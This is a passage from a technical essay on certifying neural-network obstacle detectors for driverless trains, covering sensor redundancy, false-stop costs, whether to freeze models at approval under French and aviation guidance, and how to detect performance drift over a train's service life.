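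Different sensors still share some blind spots. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that strong light can overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same time, which led to many more safety violations in tests of a self-driving system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and lidar software sometimes struggles to separate stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same object. This second example is more worrying for railways because fallen trees, rocks and stranded cars are all stationary.

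Range also limits how much combining detectors helps. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. A freight train at 120 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 556 m to stop. Neither lidar, with its typical range of under 300 m, nor radar can make out a tree at that distance, so the train must rely on its cameras alone while braking could still prevent a collision. For lidar to serve as a second detector at 300 m, with one second to react, the train would have to stay below about 85 km/h.

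Thermal cameras register heat instead of reflected light, so they are a good supplement for detecting people and animals at night. They work poorly for fallen trees and rocks, which are usually about as warm as their surroundings.

Thomas and Conrad list two further measures. One is to compare the detector's output with maps and the train's position. A map shows where the rails, buffer stops and platforms are, so it can be used to correct a network that has misjudged a curve. But it won't show new obstacles, such as a fallen tree.

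The other measure is a conventional checker that examines the output of the learned component. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes a program that confirms railway signs after a network has recognised them. The researchers note that signs the network failed to recognise need other safeguards. The same applies to obstacles. The checker can reduce false alarms, but it does little about misses because it has nothing to examine when the network reports no obstacle. Engineers could instead have the checker look for evidence that the track is clear, such as two unbroken rails all the way to the braking point. The train would then also stop for snow, tall grass and every curve that hides the rails.

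### The price in stopped trains

In Gleirscher and colleagues' design, each of the six channels can stop the train on its own, so the false alarms of all six count. Tagiew cites a limit from the KOMPAS research project of at most one false emergency braking per 10,000 hours. If the channels raise false alarms independently, each may cause only one per 60,000 hours, or one in about 2.2 billion decisions at ten decisions a second. Independence makes false stops more frequent, because six channels that all raised the same false alarms would stop the train no more often than one. Even at the KOMPAS limit, a fleet of 100 trains each running 5,000 hours a year would make 50 needless emergency stops a year.

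The developer could require two of the three modules to report an obstacle before the train brakes. This would remove most independent false alarms, but the train would keep going when two modules miss the same obstacle. If each module has a miss probability of 0.0016 and the modules are perfectly independent, the hazard rate rises from $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ to $6.4 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, more than six times the target. Unless the individual modules improve a lot, the design can't both meet the target and keep false alarms to a comfortable number.

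Experiments with small systems show the same trade-off. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reports tests of a road vehicle that uses a camera to confirm what its radar has found. The vehicle braked in all 33 staged emergencies, but also in all three staged drives without an emergency. It braked in 29 of 33 ordinary drives, each time for a real obstacle. The researchers expect a higher threshold to reduce false stops but increase missed obstacles. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), a simulated train that read signals with a neural network was perfectly safe without any extra checks, but only because it kept stopping for red signals that didn't exist and made no progress.

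Nagao and Machida's results give an idea of how often different detectors would disagree. A single detector was right about 80.6% of objects. With five detectors, all of them were right about 62.8%, so at least one was wrong about more than a third of the objects. The simulated scenes were busy streets, and a railway track is nearly always empty, so detectors on a train would disagree far fewer times per hour.

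Trials on real railways are still too short to measure the rate of needless stops. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes 49 driverless runs between Hengelo and Enschede in the Netherlands in 2025, with a safety driver on board and no passengers. The train used stereo cameras and lidar. Most false alarms were caused by people standing safely behind the platform line and by trains on the neighbouring track in curves. The runs lasted 9 hours and 45 minutes in total. Even with no needless stops, that would only show that the rate is below about one every three hours. Checking the KOMPAS limit takes some 30,000 hours without a needless stop.

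Someone also has to deal with a stopped train. When the Dutch train's perception system failed, the train braked and stayed stopped until the system recovered, and a remote driver in Utrecht could take over. Similarly, the train design in *Standardisation Consideration for Autonomous Train Control* (Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte, 2022) switches to remote or manual control if the channels disagree permanently. An operator that relies on voting therefore needs enough remote drivers for all the trains that might stop at once, for example on a foggy morning.

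### Does independence last?

Evidence of independence between detectors, accepted by an assessor when the train enters service, covers the obstacles, cameras and weather of that time. Gottschalk and colleagues doubt that arguments based on weakly correlated channels hold up when conditions change over time or between places.

The conventional programs matter most when new kinds of obstacle appear after approval. Suppose that ten years after approval a new kind makes up one encounter in 1,000, and all three networks miss it because it wasn't in their training data. If each conventional program still misses only 4% of these obstacles, independently, the undetected ones add about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour to the hazard rate, or 5% of the target. If each misses half of them, the addition is $10^{-5}$, or 100 times the target. A rule such as "report anything that sticks up between the rails"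 doesn't become outdated as quickly as what a network has learned about how vehicles look. This favors the mixed design if the developer never intends to update the networks. But programmers tune such rules on pictures too, probably from the same years as the networks' training pictures.

The cameras also age together. All six collect the same dirt and vibrate on the same train, and if the original model goes out of production, the workshop will probably replace them all with the same successor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults in which weather combines with wear or with a sensor that has shifted out of position. The symptoms can look like ordinary clutter in the scene, so software that combines the sensors may treat them as real, and diagnostics that check for one fault at a time may miss them.

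The operator will see more disagreements if one channel deteriorates, but not if all six deteriorate in the same way, because they will still agree that the track is clear. An operator who relies on redundancy should therefore repeat the joint test every few years, with the train's current cameras and new kinds of obstacle, and count the obstacles that all the channels miss. This doesn't require any change to the model. A railway could manage such a test for the 1% target, but not for $10^{-7}$ per hour on the suburban line.

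## Why freeze the model when it enters service?

A test result is evidence about one set of weights. If a network keeps learning after the test, the train soon carries a network that nobody has tested. This is the main reason to freeze a model when it enters service, and it is a very strong one. The reasons for keeping the same release until the operator scraps the train are separate and much weaker.

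### The French authority's four requirements

EPSF set out four requirements for learned components, R1 to R4, in its October 2023 note. The note has no legal force. An internal working group wrote it as a collection of initial thoughts and acknowledged that EPSF has no expertise in machine learning. But French rules did not cover the subject at the time, so the note is a useful guide to what an authority would ask.

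Under R1, the applicant must demonstrate an accuracy level for each of the network's outputs within a stated scope of use. EPSF traces the errors specific to learned models to three causes: the chosen type of network may be unable to correctly separate, say, obstacles from clear track; the training data may leave out situations that occur in service; or training may settle on weights that are not the best available. Freezing the model keeps these errors the same from day to day, so a tester can measure how often they occur. Boucault and colleagues doubt that a network's accuracy can be formally proved and expect the demonstration to be partly statistical, which makes fixed weights more important.

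EPSF adds that the computer hardware in service must have the same configuration as the hardware used in the validation tests, so freezing the weights alone is not enough.

Under R2, the applicant must monitor the detector to ensure that its accuracy holds over time. EPSF expects that accuracy can fall even if the weights never change, for example when a camera ages, a workshop fits a new sensor with a different sensitivity, the windscreen in front of the camera changes colour, or the railway introduces a new type of signal gantry. This requirement could be an argument for learning in service, since a network that kept learning might adapt to a yellowing windscreen. EPSF instead asks whether authorities should review the certification periodically.

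Under R3, investigators must be able to reproduce what the network did before an accident. Suppose a driverless train hits a fallen tree at dusk. The investigators load the weights the train was using, feed in the recorded images and see whether the network reports a clear track. If it does, the network failed, and they can alter the images to find out why, for example by brightening the trunk. If it reports the tree, they look for the fault elsewhere, perhaps in the voter or the brakes. But if the weights have changed since the accident, a correct answer in the replay doesn't show that the network was right at the time. EPSF concludes that, for now, learning must stop when the model enters service and the train must record the network's inputs in a robust "black box".

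Under R4, people must have the skills and tools to examine the network's output critically. Investigators with plenty of time can hire specialists, but just after an accident they have to decide quickly whether the network might be to blame and, if so, whether to suspend every identical detector. Freezing the model simplifies that decision because all trains with the same release share any flaw in it. If 100 trains had each learned separately, investigators would have to examine 100 networks. The disadvantage is that one accident can stop the whole fleet.

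### Does a replay really require frozen weights?

In the same note, EPSF asks whether freezing is necessary and sufficient for reproducing an accident. It is neither.

Freezing the model is not enough for investigators, who also need its inputs, and these are hard to record. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up 6.2 megabytes uncompressed. At ten images a second, one camera produces 224 gigabytes an hour, and the six cameras in Gleirscher and colleagues' freight-train design would produce 1.3 terabytes. Ordinary video compression would greatly reduce this, but it changes the pixels slightly, and a tiny change to an image can change a network's answer. When rerun on a compressed recording, the network might therefore detect a tree that it missed on the day.

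EPSF also doesn't specify where in the processing chain to record. If the train stores the images just before they enter the network, investigators can replay the network exactly but can't check whether earlier processing had already degraded them. If it stores raw sensor data, investigators can check both the network and the earlier processing, but they also need the exact version of that processing.

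Freezing is not necessary for replaying an accident with the right version of the model, because the train could save a copy of the model's weights whenever they changed. A network with 50 million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes. Saving a copy every night for 35 years would take about 2.6 terabytes, which is a trivial amount of storage.

Saved copies let investigators see how an untested network failed, but they don't ensure that anyone tests it beforehand. The replay argument is therefore weaker than EPSF's summary suggests, and R1 provides the better argument for freezing the model.

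### What learning in service would do to the evidence

A train that runs 5,000 hours a year and meets an obstacle every 770 hours meets six or seven a year. It would need 46 years to meet 299, the number needed to support a miss probability below 1%. If its network adjusted its weights every night, no version would meet enough obstacles for us to measure its reliability.

The operator could test each night's version on 299 stored obstacles before using it in service. With 100 trains, there would be 36,500 updates a year. If one update in 1,000 raised the miss probability to 1%, about 36 updates a year would be harmful. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles passes the test 5% of the time, so about two of these updates would enter service each year. This calculation assumes new obstacles every night. If the operator reused the same 299, more harmful updates would probably pass.

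Retraining can also break cases that used to work. The toy detector weights blocked width by $\alpha$ and contrast by $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0$, it stops for the dark trunk but misses a pale branch across half the track ($w = 0.5$, $c = 0.9$), which scores 0.06, below the threshold of 0.1. The developer adds pale branches to the training data, and retraining produces $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. The train now stops for the branch, which scores 0.4, but hits the dark trunk, which scores 0. If the test set contains more pale branches than dark trunks, the developer will record this as an improvement.

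Gottschalk and colleagues' letter classifiers, which were about 91% accurate and had an error correlation of 0.71, suggest how common this is. If two networks have the same error rate $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of cases that the new one gets wrong and the old one got right is

$$(1-\rho)\,p\,(1-p) = 0.29 \times 0.09 \times 0.91 \approx 2.4\%$$

Replacing one network with the other would leave the accuracy at 91%, but about a quarter of the new network's mistakes would be on letters that the old one had read correctly. Reading letters is very different from detecting railway obstacles, and a developer who starts from the old weights and makes small adjustments would probably introduce fewer new mistakes. The calculation still shows why unchanged average accuracy is poor evidence that an update is harmless.

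Data from the field are also hard to trust. Supervised learning needs a correct label for every image, and a driverless train has nobody on board to supply one. If the network uses its own outputs as labels, it learns from its mistakes as though they were correct. For example, if a train pushed through thin branches without detecting them, the network would gradually learn that branches are clear track. Anyone can also influence what the cameras record by putting objects beside an open line. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, lists data quality, cyber threats and model updates among the things AI systems may be sensitive to.

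A frozen model cannot learn from bad data while it is in service on the train. Bad data can still get into the training set of a later release, but people have time to inspect the images first. A model that is never updated also avoids this second risk after approval, because it has no later releases.

### How aviation treats trained models

Aviation regulators have reached the same conclusion about learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, which adapts during operation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports the FAA's warning that a learning system may adapt in ways that worsen its performance and weaken its original safety profile. For learned AI, developers can do the safety work during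 design and validation, according to the FAA statement quoted by Urban Air Mobility News.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the two regulators' approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they write as future applicants. They report that the FAA's first approvals will be for static models, which are not updated after deployment. However, the FAA distinguishes algorithms under the designer's direct control from those that adapt in operation. This distinction gives no reason to forbid a new release that the designer has trained and tested on the ground, because that release is still under the designer's control.

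In Europe, EASA's guidance also focuses on a static model under configuration control, meaning that the developer records which version is installed and how it was produced. EUROCAE and SAE International, two standards bodies, are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for this kind of model. In its first stage, the developer trains and checks the model on the ground. In the second, the developer implements it on the aircraft's computer and shows that it still behaves the same way. According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), the model description passed between the stages leaves out the learning rate and the loss function, which are used only in training, so the installed model lacks information it would need to keep learning.

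The standard is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible working group's page, still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027.

It would also be of limited help with an obstacle detector. Aviation grades components by design assurance level, from A for the most critical to D for those with minor effects on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA also initially excludes learned components at A and B, citing limited experience and missing methods for the most critical uses. A single failure of a detector that replaces the driver's eyes can cause a fatal collision, so the detector would probably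 belong in level A or B.

In a trial project that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, Collins Aerospace replaced a computation-heavy program with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA agreed on how Collins could show compliance at level D. The project is far from a driverless train because the pilot can ignore bad advice from the network.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a third issue of its guidance for comment, extending it beyond such assistants to advanced automation in which the human may be remote or absent. The comment period ended on 12 August. EASA had proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In its 2026 summary of this work, it tells authorities to ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift and falling performance after deployment. The aviation example therefore supports making freezing a condition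 of approval, along with further checks.

### "A human will not evolve"

An operator who replaces one tested release with another avoids both running an untested network and having a different network on each train. Keeping a single release for 35 years therefore needs some other justification.

One argument for freezing the model is that what counts as an obstacle doesn't change. This argument applies to concept drift, which occurs when the correct answer for a given input changes. Spam filters suffer badly from concept drift because spammers keep changing their messages to get through, but a tree across the rails will be as much of an obstacle in 2060 as in 2030.

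Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), both at Siemens, use this reasoning for safe.trAIn in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*. The project's safety argument rests on a list of 22 ways AI can undermine safety, and the developer has to show that each is under control. Zeller and Schnitzer set concept drift aside as irrelevant because they assume that the obstacles won't change significantly and that humans, for example, won't evolve during a train's lifetime.

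That is right about humans, but data drift, a change in the images the detector receives, is a separate entry on the list. New vehicles, clothes and cameras can change the images even if people and trees stay the same. Zeller and Schnitzer state that controlling data drift requires a monitor that automatically detects significant changes in the images or the network's performance in real time. Methods for doing this exist, but safe.trAIn did not apply them to its detector.

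Concept drift can also happen when people change the rules. In EPSF's example, the train brakes for animals. If an operator decided that trains should no longer make emergency stops for hares, the correct response to a picture of a hare would change. A network that only outputs "obstacle" or "clear" would then need retraining, but if the network labelled hares separately, engineers would only have to change the conventional software that acts on the label.

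Zeller and Schnitzer expect driverless trains to run in an open world that engineers can't fully specify in advance and that changes over the system's life. They conclude that developers need repeated cycles of development and testing, and they do not propose a model that is never updated. The project also failed to show that it had dealt with several other entries on the list, including the gap between synthetic and real images and unreliability in rare situations. Freezing a model permanently would preserve those weaknesses as well as its strengths.

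### Safety must not regress

According to EPSF, the basic principle of railway safety is that a change must not lower the overall level of safety. A developer can use this principle to argue against updates. A fleet of 100 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year meets about 650 obstacles a year. If the fleet has missed none in ten years, those 6,500 encounters support a miss probability below 0.05%. A new release has no such record, and it may miss obstacles that the old one always detected.

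This is the best argument for a never-updated model, but it has two weaknesses. First, EPSF describes the principle as also requiring railways to preserve the level of safety over time, and safety can fall if the railway changes and the detector doesn't. Second, ten years of good performance are mainly evidence about the obstacles and cameras of those ten years.

The principle also doesn't require a new release to detect every obstacle the old one did. The targets for an explicit risk estimate limit the rate of each hazardous situation, so a release that misses a few of those obstacles can still pass if the overall rate stays below the limit.

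Never updating the model also weakens the reason for replaying accidents. EPSF wants replays so that railways can find root causes and learn from them. If investigators discover in the third year that the network misses cable drums, the operator can lower the speed limit, withdraw the detector from some lines or put drivers back in the cab, but can't correct the network for the remaining 32 years.

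### Does avoiding new approvals save money?

Each new release needs tests, an independent assessment and possibly a new decision from the authority. The effort this takes depends largely on the target. At half an hour per staged obstacle, the test for the 1% target takes about 150 hours, which an operator could repeat every few years. A target of $10^{-7}$ per hour on a line of average risk needs two years of round-the-clock testing, which would give a developer good reason to do it only once.

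But a model that is never updated can still need re-approval, because few manufacturers will supply the same processor boards and cameras 35 years later. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's guidance, changing the computer that runs the model requires an analysis of which evidence is still valid, and the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. EPSF's demand for identical hardware in testing and service also suggests that new hardware would need reassessment. The operator may therefore have to pay for much of an assessment in 2045 just to keep a network trained in the 2020s.

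### When the training expires

EPSF accepts the training as valid only while its data match what the detector receives, so the applicant must also manage the "learning expiry period" described in the note. An applicant proposing a never-updated model would have to explain how the operator will notice that the training has expired and what will happen then.

One answer is to test the same weights again on new obstacles, say 299 every five years, and renew the approval if the detector passes. Over 35 years this means six further tests, which is affordable, but passing all of them is difficult. Even a detector with a miss probability of 0.035%, which passes each test 90% of the time, has only about a 53% chance of passing all six, assuming that neither the railway nor the cameras change. Larger tests that tolerate a few misses would improve its chances. The applicant would still need a plan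 for a failed test, which would have to include a new release, a driver or a much slower train.

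## What changes on the railway after the model is frozen, and would anyone notice?

A frozen model gives the same answer to the same image for as long as the train runs, but the images change. Researchers have measured large drops in detector performance in darkness, fog and unfamiliar railway scenes. They know much less about how performance declines as a model ages, because the studies that follow models over years use street cameras, portraits and satellite pictures instead of images from trains. An operator would notice some changes immediately because its own staff made them. But an operator that relied on counting missed obstacles could take about nine years to notice that the detector's miss probability had doubled.

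### Changes people make and changes that creep in

Some changes are planned and recorded, so the operator can test the detector before and after them. A workshop replaces a camera or windscreen, the operator moves trains to another line or extends the timetable into the night, or the infrastructure manager puts up new signals. EPSF leaves open whether the usual railway procedure for assessing a change is enough to monitor the equipment in front of the neural network. The procedure would help only if the workshop treats the windscreen as part of the detector. A buyer who orders a cheaper windscreen with a slight green tint may not realise that this affects a safety function. Photographing a printed test card through the new glass would reveal the difference in a few minutes.

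Other changes are gradual and have no specific date. Glass yellows, lenses get scratched, bushes grow towards the track, and new car models appear at level crossings. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of fixed cameras beside the track, reports that hail can break a lens, snow and ice can cover it completely, and fog leaves moisture on it that blurs the picture. A windscreen protects a train's camera from some of this, but ice and condensation also form on windscreens.

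Seasonal changes are easier to handle than new vehicle designs because seasons recur. A developer who records for a full year captures autumn leaves, low winter sun and summer growth at least once, but cannot record the new vehicles of 2050.

### A worse average without a worse model

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in service. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) divides it into the standard three types. Here $X$ is the image and $Y$ is the correct answer, "obstacle" or "clear".

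- In covariate shift, the images $P(X)$ change, but the correct answer for any given image, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. A yellowing windscreen is an example.
- In label shift, the share of each answer, $P(Y)$, changes. If a town opens a footpath beside the line, the train will meet more people on the track.
- In concept drift, which safe.trAIn set aside as irrelevant, $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes.

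Label shift leaves the miss probability alone but raises the hazard rate, because the train meets more obstacles. Covariate shift can affect the miss probability in two ways, and an operator needs to tell them apart. The images may become harder, or images of a familiar kind may become more common. If condition $i$ accounts for a share $w_i$ of the obstacles and the detector misses a fraction $p_i$ of them, the overall miss probability is

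$$p = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

Suppose the detector misses 1% of obstacles by day and 5% at night. If a tenth of the running is at night, and obstacles are equally common at all hours, it misses $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 1.4\%$ overall. The operator then adds late trains, so that four tenths of the running is at night. The detector now misses $0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 5\% = 2.6\%$, although the model, the camera and the obstacles have not changed. If obstacles were twice as common per hour at night, the miss rate with the late trains would be 3.3%.

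The same thing happens every year without a new timetable. At Berlin's latitude, a train that runs from 6:00 to 22:00 is in the dark for about half an hour a day in late June and for more than eight hours in late December. The detector in the example would miss about 1.1% of obstacles in June and 3.1% in December. A test in June, even if it was done correctly, would underestimate the miss rate for most of the year.

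This kind of shift is easy to correct for. The developer reports the miss probability separately for each condition, which takes a full test in each, and the operator recalculates the average whenever the timetable changes, without looking at any images. The calculation doesn't work for a yellowing windscreen, because the 1% and 5% miss probabilities are then out of date.

### Moving detectors to new railway images

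Most of the measurements use average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and reports fewer that aren't there. AP50, one version of the score, counts a detection as correct if the overlap between its box and the correct box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A falling score shows that a detector has got worse, but the score can't be converted into the probability of missing an object.

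Bätz and colleagues took detectors trained on everyday photographs and tested them on railway images, before and after further training on 1,500 railway images. The better of their two retrained detectors scored 54.5 for people before the extra training and 71.2 after. For road vehicles, its score rose from 31.5 to 45.5. The researchers suspect the difference lies in how railway images look, since a person on a platform is the same kind of object as a person on a pavement. Some of the gain may also come from learning how the annotators of the railway images draw their boxes.

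To compare two collections of railway images, they trained a network to mark plants pixel by pixel, once on RailSem19, published in 2019, and once on their own newer images. They scored it by overlap, the area that both the network and the annotators marked divided by the area that either marked. Over the whole image, the network scored 84.7% when trained on RailSem19 and 90.0% when trained on the newer images. Between the rails, the scores were 16.7% and 60.3%, and for low plants alone they were 0.1% and 39.9%.

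The score between the rails collapsed partly because the labelling rule changed, which is a small case of concept drift. RailSem19's annotators usually labelled plants on the track as track, and the network learned to do the same. The test also covers only 65 images, but it is still a useful warning. A developer who looked only at the score for the whole image would have seen a loss of about five points and might have accepted it.

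Bätz and colleagues trained three networks to find rails, once on RailSem19 alone and once on their own images alone. The combined scores were 38.3 against 37.6 for one network, 37.5 against 37.0 for another, and 43.2 against 45.6 for the third. Training on RailSem19, which is older and several times larger, worked about as well as training on the newer images. Rails look much the same everywhere, so a model that only has to find them may lose accuracy slowly.

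*A Data-Centric Approach to 3D Semantic Segmentation of Railway Scenes* (2025) reports the most extreme result, for a network that labels the points measured by a LiDAR. Its overlap score for buffer stops, the barriers at the end of a track, was 93.86% on the validation data, which developers use to tune a model, but below 1% on the test data. The researchers attribute the drop to validation scenes that closely resembled the training scenes. The network's score for people was still about 78% on the test data. An assessor who accepted the validation score for buffer stops would have approved a detector that failed to recognise them in the test data.

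### Night, fog and rain

Guo and Rambach (2025), in *SynRailObs*, trained detectors on synthetic pictures, made by pasting obstacles into frames from videos of moving trains. They tested them on real objects at an 80-metre site in Chengdu with machines that produce rain and smog. The average scores of four detectors, as AP50, ranged as follows:

| Condition | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
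| Normal | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| Rain | 49.7 | 53.9 |
| Fog | 36.1 | 46.8 |
| Darkness | 29.1 | 34.1 |

Darkness roughly halved the score. Guo and Rambach suggest that their training images included too few dark scenes, and the background frames they list are sunny, rainy or snowy. They call the results in fog and darkness unacceptable for safety-critical use.

They also scored whole events, each a 15-second video in which the majority of 150 frames decided the answer. The detectors were right on 93% to 97% of these events on the two types of track tested. So a detector that scores near 60 can have a much higher chance of noticing an obstacle at some point, at least within 80 metres, but a train travelling at 130 km/h needs about 650 metres to stop.

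There are larger tests for roads. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 images from clear days and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night without further training. The largest drop in score was 62.9%, at night. The least robust detector kept on average 69% of its clear-weather score. The clear and bad-weather images come from different collections, so differences in cameras and streets may also have affected the scores. The night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, which is very few to support the finding that detection suffers most for large vehicles.

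Developers would train a railway detector on night images before freezing it. These experiments still matter for a frozen model because they show how much performance a detector can lose in conditions its developers left out, and some of the conditions in 2050 will be ones they left out.

### Do models get worse with age?

A model can fall behind a newer one without getting worse, so a study can only tell the two apart if it compares the model with both the newer one and its own earlier performance. Turkcan, Zang and colleagues (2024) made both comparisons in *Constellation Dataset*, using images from a camera on a building above a Manhattan junction. They trained one detector on images from 2019 and 2020 and another on images from 2023, then tested each on both periods.

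| Trained on | Tested on | People | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/2020 | 2019/2020 | 74.4 | 99.0 |
| 2019/2020 | 2023 | 77.8 | 93.5 |
| 2023 | 2019/2020 | 59.7 | 97.2 |
| 2023 | 2023 | 88.1 | 97.5 |

On the 2023 images, the older detector scored ten points lower for people than the newer one. Turkcan and colleagues conclude that operators should collect data and refine their models regularly. But the older detector scored slightly higher for people in 2023 than in its own period, so it had not decayed at that task. Its score for vehicles fell by 5.5 points in about three years, with the same camera above the same street. The safety case for a never-updated model depends on how much the model's own scores fall in this way, while the gap to a newer model bears on whether the railway could be safer.

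Longer records exist only for tasks far from the railway. Holzinger and Colletti trained networks to tell men from women in 37,921 portraits of American school-leavers from 1905 to 2013. They trained each network on portraits up to a given year and tested it on later ones. The convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, were right about 93% of the time on portraits from the training period and about 79% on later ones. A much simpler network was right about 69% of the time on portraits from the training period and lost only seven points on later ones. General-purpose networks, in which the researchers retrained only the last layer, lost between eight and ten points.

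Hairstyles and clothes change faster than the outline of a person standing on a track, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to what would happen on a railway. The more relevant finding is that the networks that fitted their own period best lost the most, because they relied on details specific to it. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) found a similar pattern across datasets from different places. Specialised pedestrian detectors did well on the dataset they were trained on, but a general object detector did better on others. A developer who picks the release with the best test score may therefore be picking one whose accuracy will fall faster. This matters much more if the release has to last 35 years than if it will be replaced in two.

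Satellite image classification gives a rough time scale for drift. In *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026), one model stayed acceptable for about five years on average, and clear drift appeared after about six. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows a steadily widening gap between a model trained once in January 2012 and one updated every month. These results don't carry over to trains, but neither suggests that several decades is a safe default.

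The missing experiment is to film the same line every few years and test one unchanged detector on each set of recordings. Bätz and colleagues compare twelve public railway datasets by their labels, scenes and image quality, but their comparison does not include the year of recording.

### What a monitor of the inputs can and can't see

Nobody labels the images a train's detector processes in service. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains that, for radar, the error rate can't be computed directly without the right answers. The same is true for trains, and the detector gives no sign of its most dangerous errors. If it misses a person who then steps off the track, its log records the track as clear.

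*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of practice, sorts monitors by whether they need the right answers. Some do, because they track the model's error rate. Others compare the distribution of recent data with that of older data, which doesn't require the answers, but they may also report harmless shifts.

An input monitor for a train could start from a few numbers that the developer calculates for every test image before approval, such as its brightness, its sharpness and the strength of each colour, or values from inside the network. The distribution of these numbers becomes the reference. In service, the train calculates the same numbers, and every month a program measures how far their distribution has moved from the reference and alerts the operator if it has passed a set limit. A yellowing windscreen would appear as a slow loss of blue, and moisture behind the glass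 as a loss of sharpness.

Setting the monitor's limit is the hard part. At ten images a second and 5,000 hours a year, one train produces about 15 million images a month. With that many, an ordinary significance test will detect differences far too small to matter, so the limit has to be based on the size of the shift. The monitor also has to compare new images with approval data from the same season, or it will react every autumn. If it compared each October with the previous one instead, it would miss gradual changes, such as a windscreen yellowing a little each year for 35 years.

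This kind of monitor also misses rare objects. If a new type of vehicle appears in a few hundred of 15 million images, the averages barely change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for checks on both single unusual inputs and shifts in the data as a whole. Judging single images is a separate problem, which arises with any new kind of obstacle.

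*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor designed to avoid alarms about harmless shifts in the data. It compares several models that agreed on the training data. They should continue to agree if the new data are harmless, and start to differ where the training data no longer determine the answer. In tests on standard benchmarks and hospital records, the monitor raised few false alarms. On a train, it could miss failures because networks trained on similar pictures tend to make the same mistakes. If they all mistook a dark trunk for ballast, they would agree and the monitor would raise no alarm.

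safe.trAIn's safety argument called for a drift monitor, but the project never applied one to its detector, as Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge. An earlier account of the project's development process, *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), lists a change in the operating environment among the reasons to start a new round of development. So the project most often cited as a model for certifying such detectors assumed both that drift would happen and that somebody would respond to it with a new version. It did not show how the drift would come to light.

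### Counting misses takes years

The most direct approach is to count the obstacles the detector misses and raise an alarm when there are too many. Suppose a small fleet meets 100 obstacles a year, and the detector's miss rate has risen from 1% at approval to 2%. The operator wants a rule that raises an alarm at most 5% of the time if the miss rate hasn't changed, and 80% of the time if it has doubled.

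The shortest fixed test that achieves this is to wait for about 905 obstacles and raise the alarm if the detector has missed 15 or more. If the detector misses 1% of obstacles, the operator would expect nine misses and would raise the alarm about 4% of the time. At a 2% miss rate, the operator would expect 18 misses and would raise the alarm 80% of the time. At 100 obstacles a year, the test takes nine years, or nearly ten if the operator also wants to detect an improvement.

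A sequential test, which recalculates the evidence after every obstacle, is faster. By Wald's formula, it would need about 490 obstacles on average, or five years. But both calculations assume that the operator learns of every miss. If half the misses leave no trace because the person walked away in time, the waiting time doubles.

A larger fleet would finish the fixed test sooner. With 100 trains meeting about 650 obstacles a year in total, it would take 17 months. But with a fleet of any size, it would still take about 18 misses to find out, and some would be collisions. Severe failures are much easier to notice. If the miss probability jumped from 1% to 10%, the operator could raise the alarm at the second miss among 29 obstacles, which the small fleet would meet in less than four months.

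Staging obstacles avoids the wait for real ones. 905 staged approaches take about 450 hours at half an hour each. But the test crew will put out the kinds of obstacle it already has in mind.

### Signals that arrive earlier than misses

Dirt or yellowing glass would probably shorten the distance at which the detector first reports an obstacle long before causing outright misses. This distance can be measured for every detected obstacle, whereas misses are rare yes-or-no events.

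Suppose that, at approval, the detector first reported obstacles at 600 m on average, with a standard deviation of 150 m. To notice a fall of 60 m, with the same 5% and 80% as before, the operator needs

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842) \times 150}{60}\right)^2 \approx 39$$

obstacles. The small fleet would meet them in under five months. The figures are invented, and the operator would have to compare like with like, since a branch is visible later than a lorry. The principle doesn't depend on them. This signal does nothing to reveal a type of obstacle that the detector never reports.

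Somebody or something else has to see the obstacles the detector misses. Track workers, station staff and drivers of other trains report things on the line, and workshop staff find branches and dents under the front of the train. The operator can check each report against the detector's log for that place and time. A second sensor can check the detector continuously. If the LiDAR detects an object at 200 m that the camera network missed at 600 m, the train's own data contains a record of the error.

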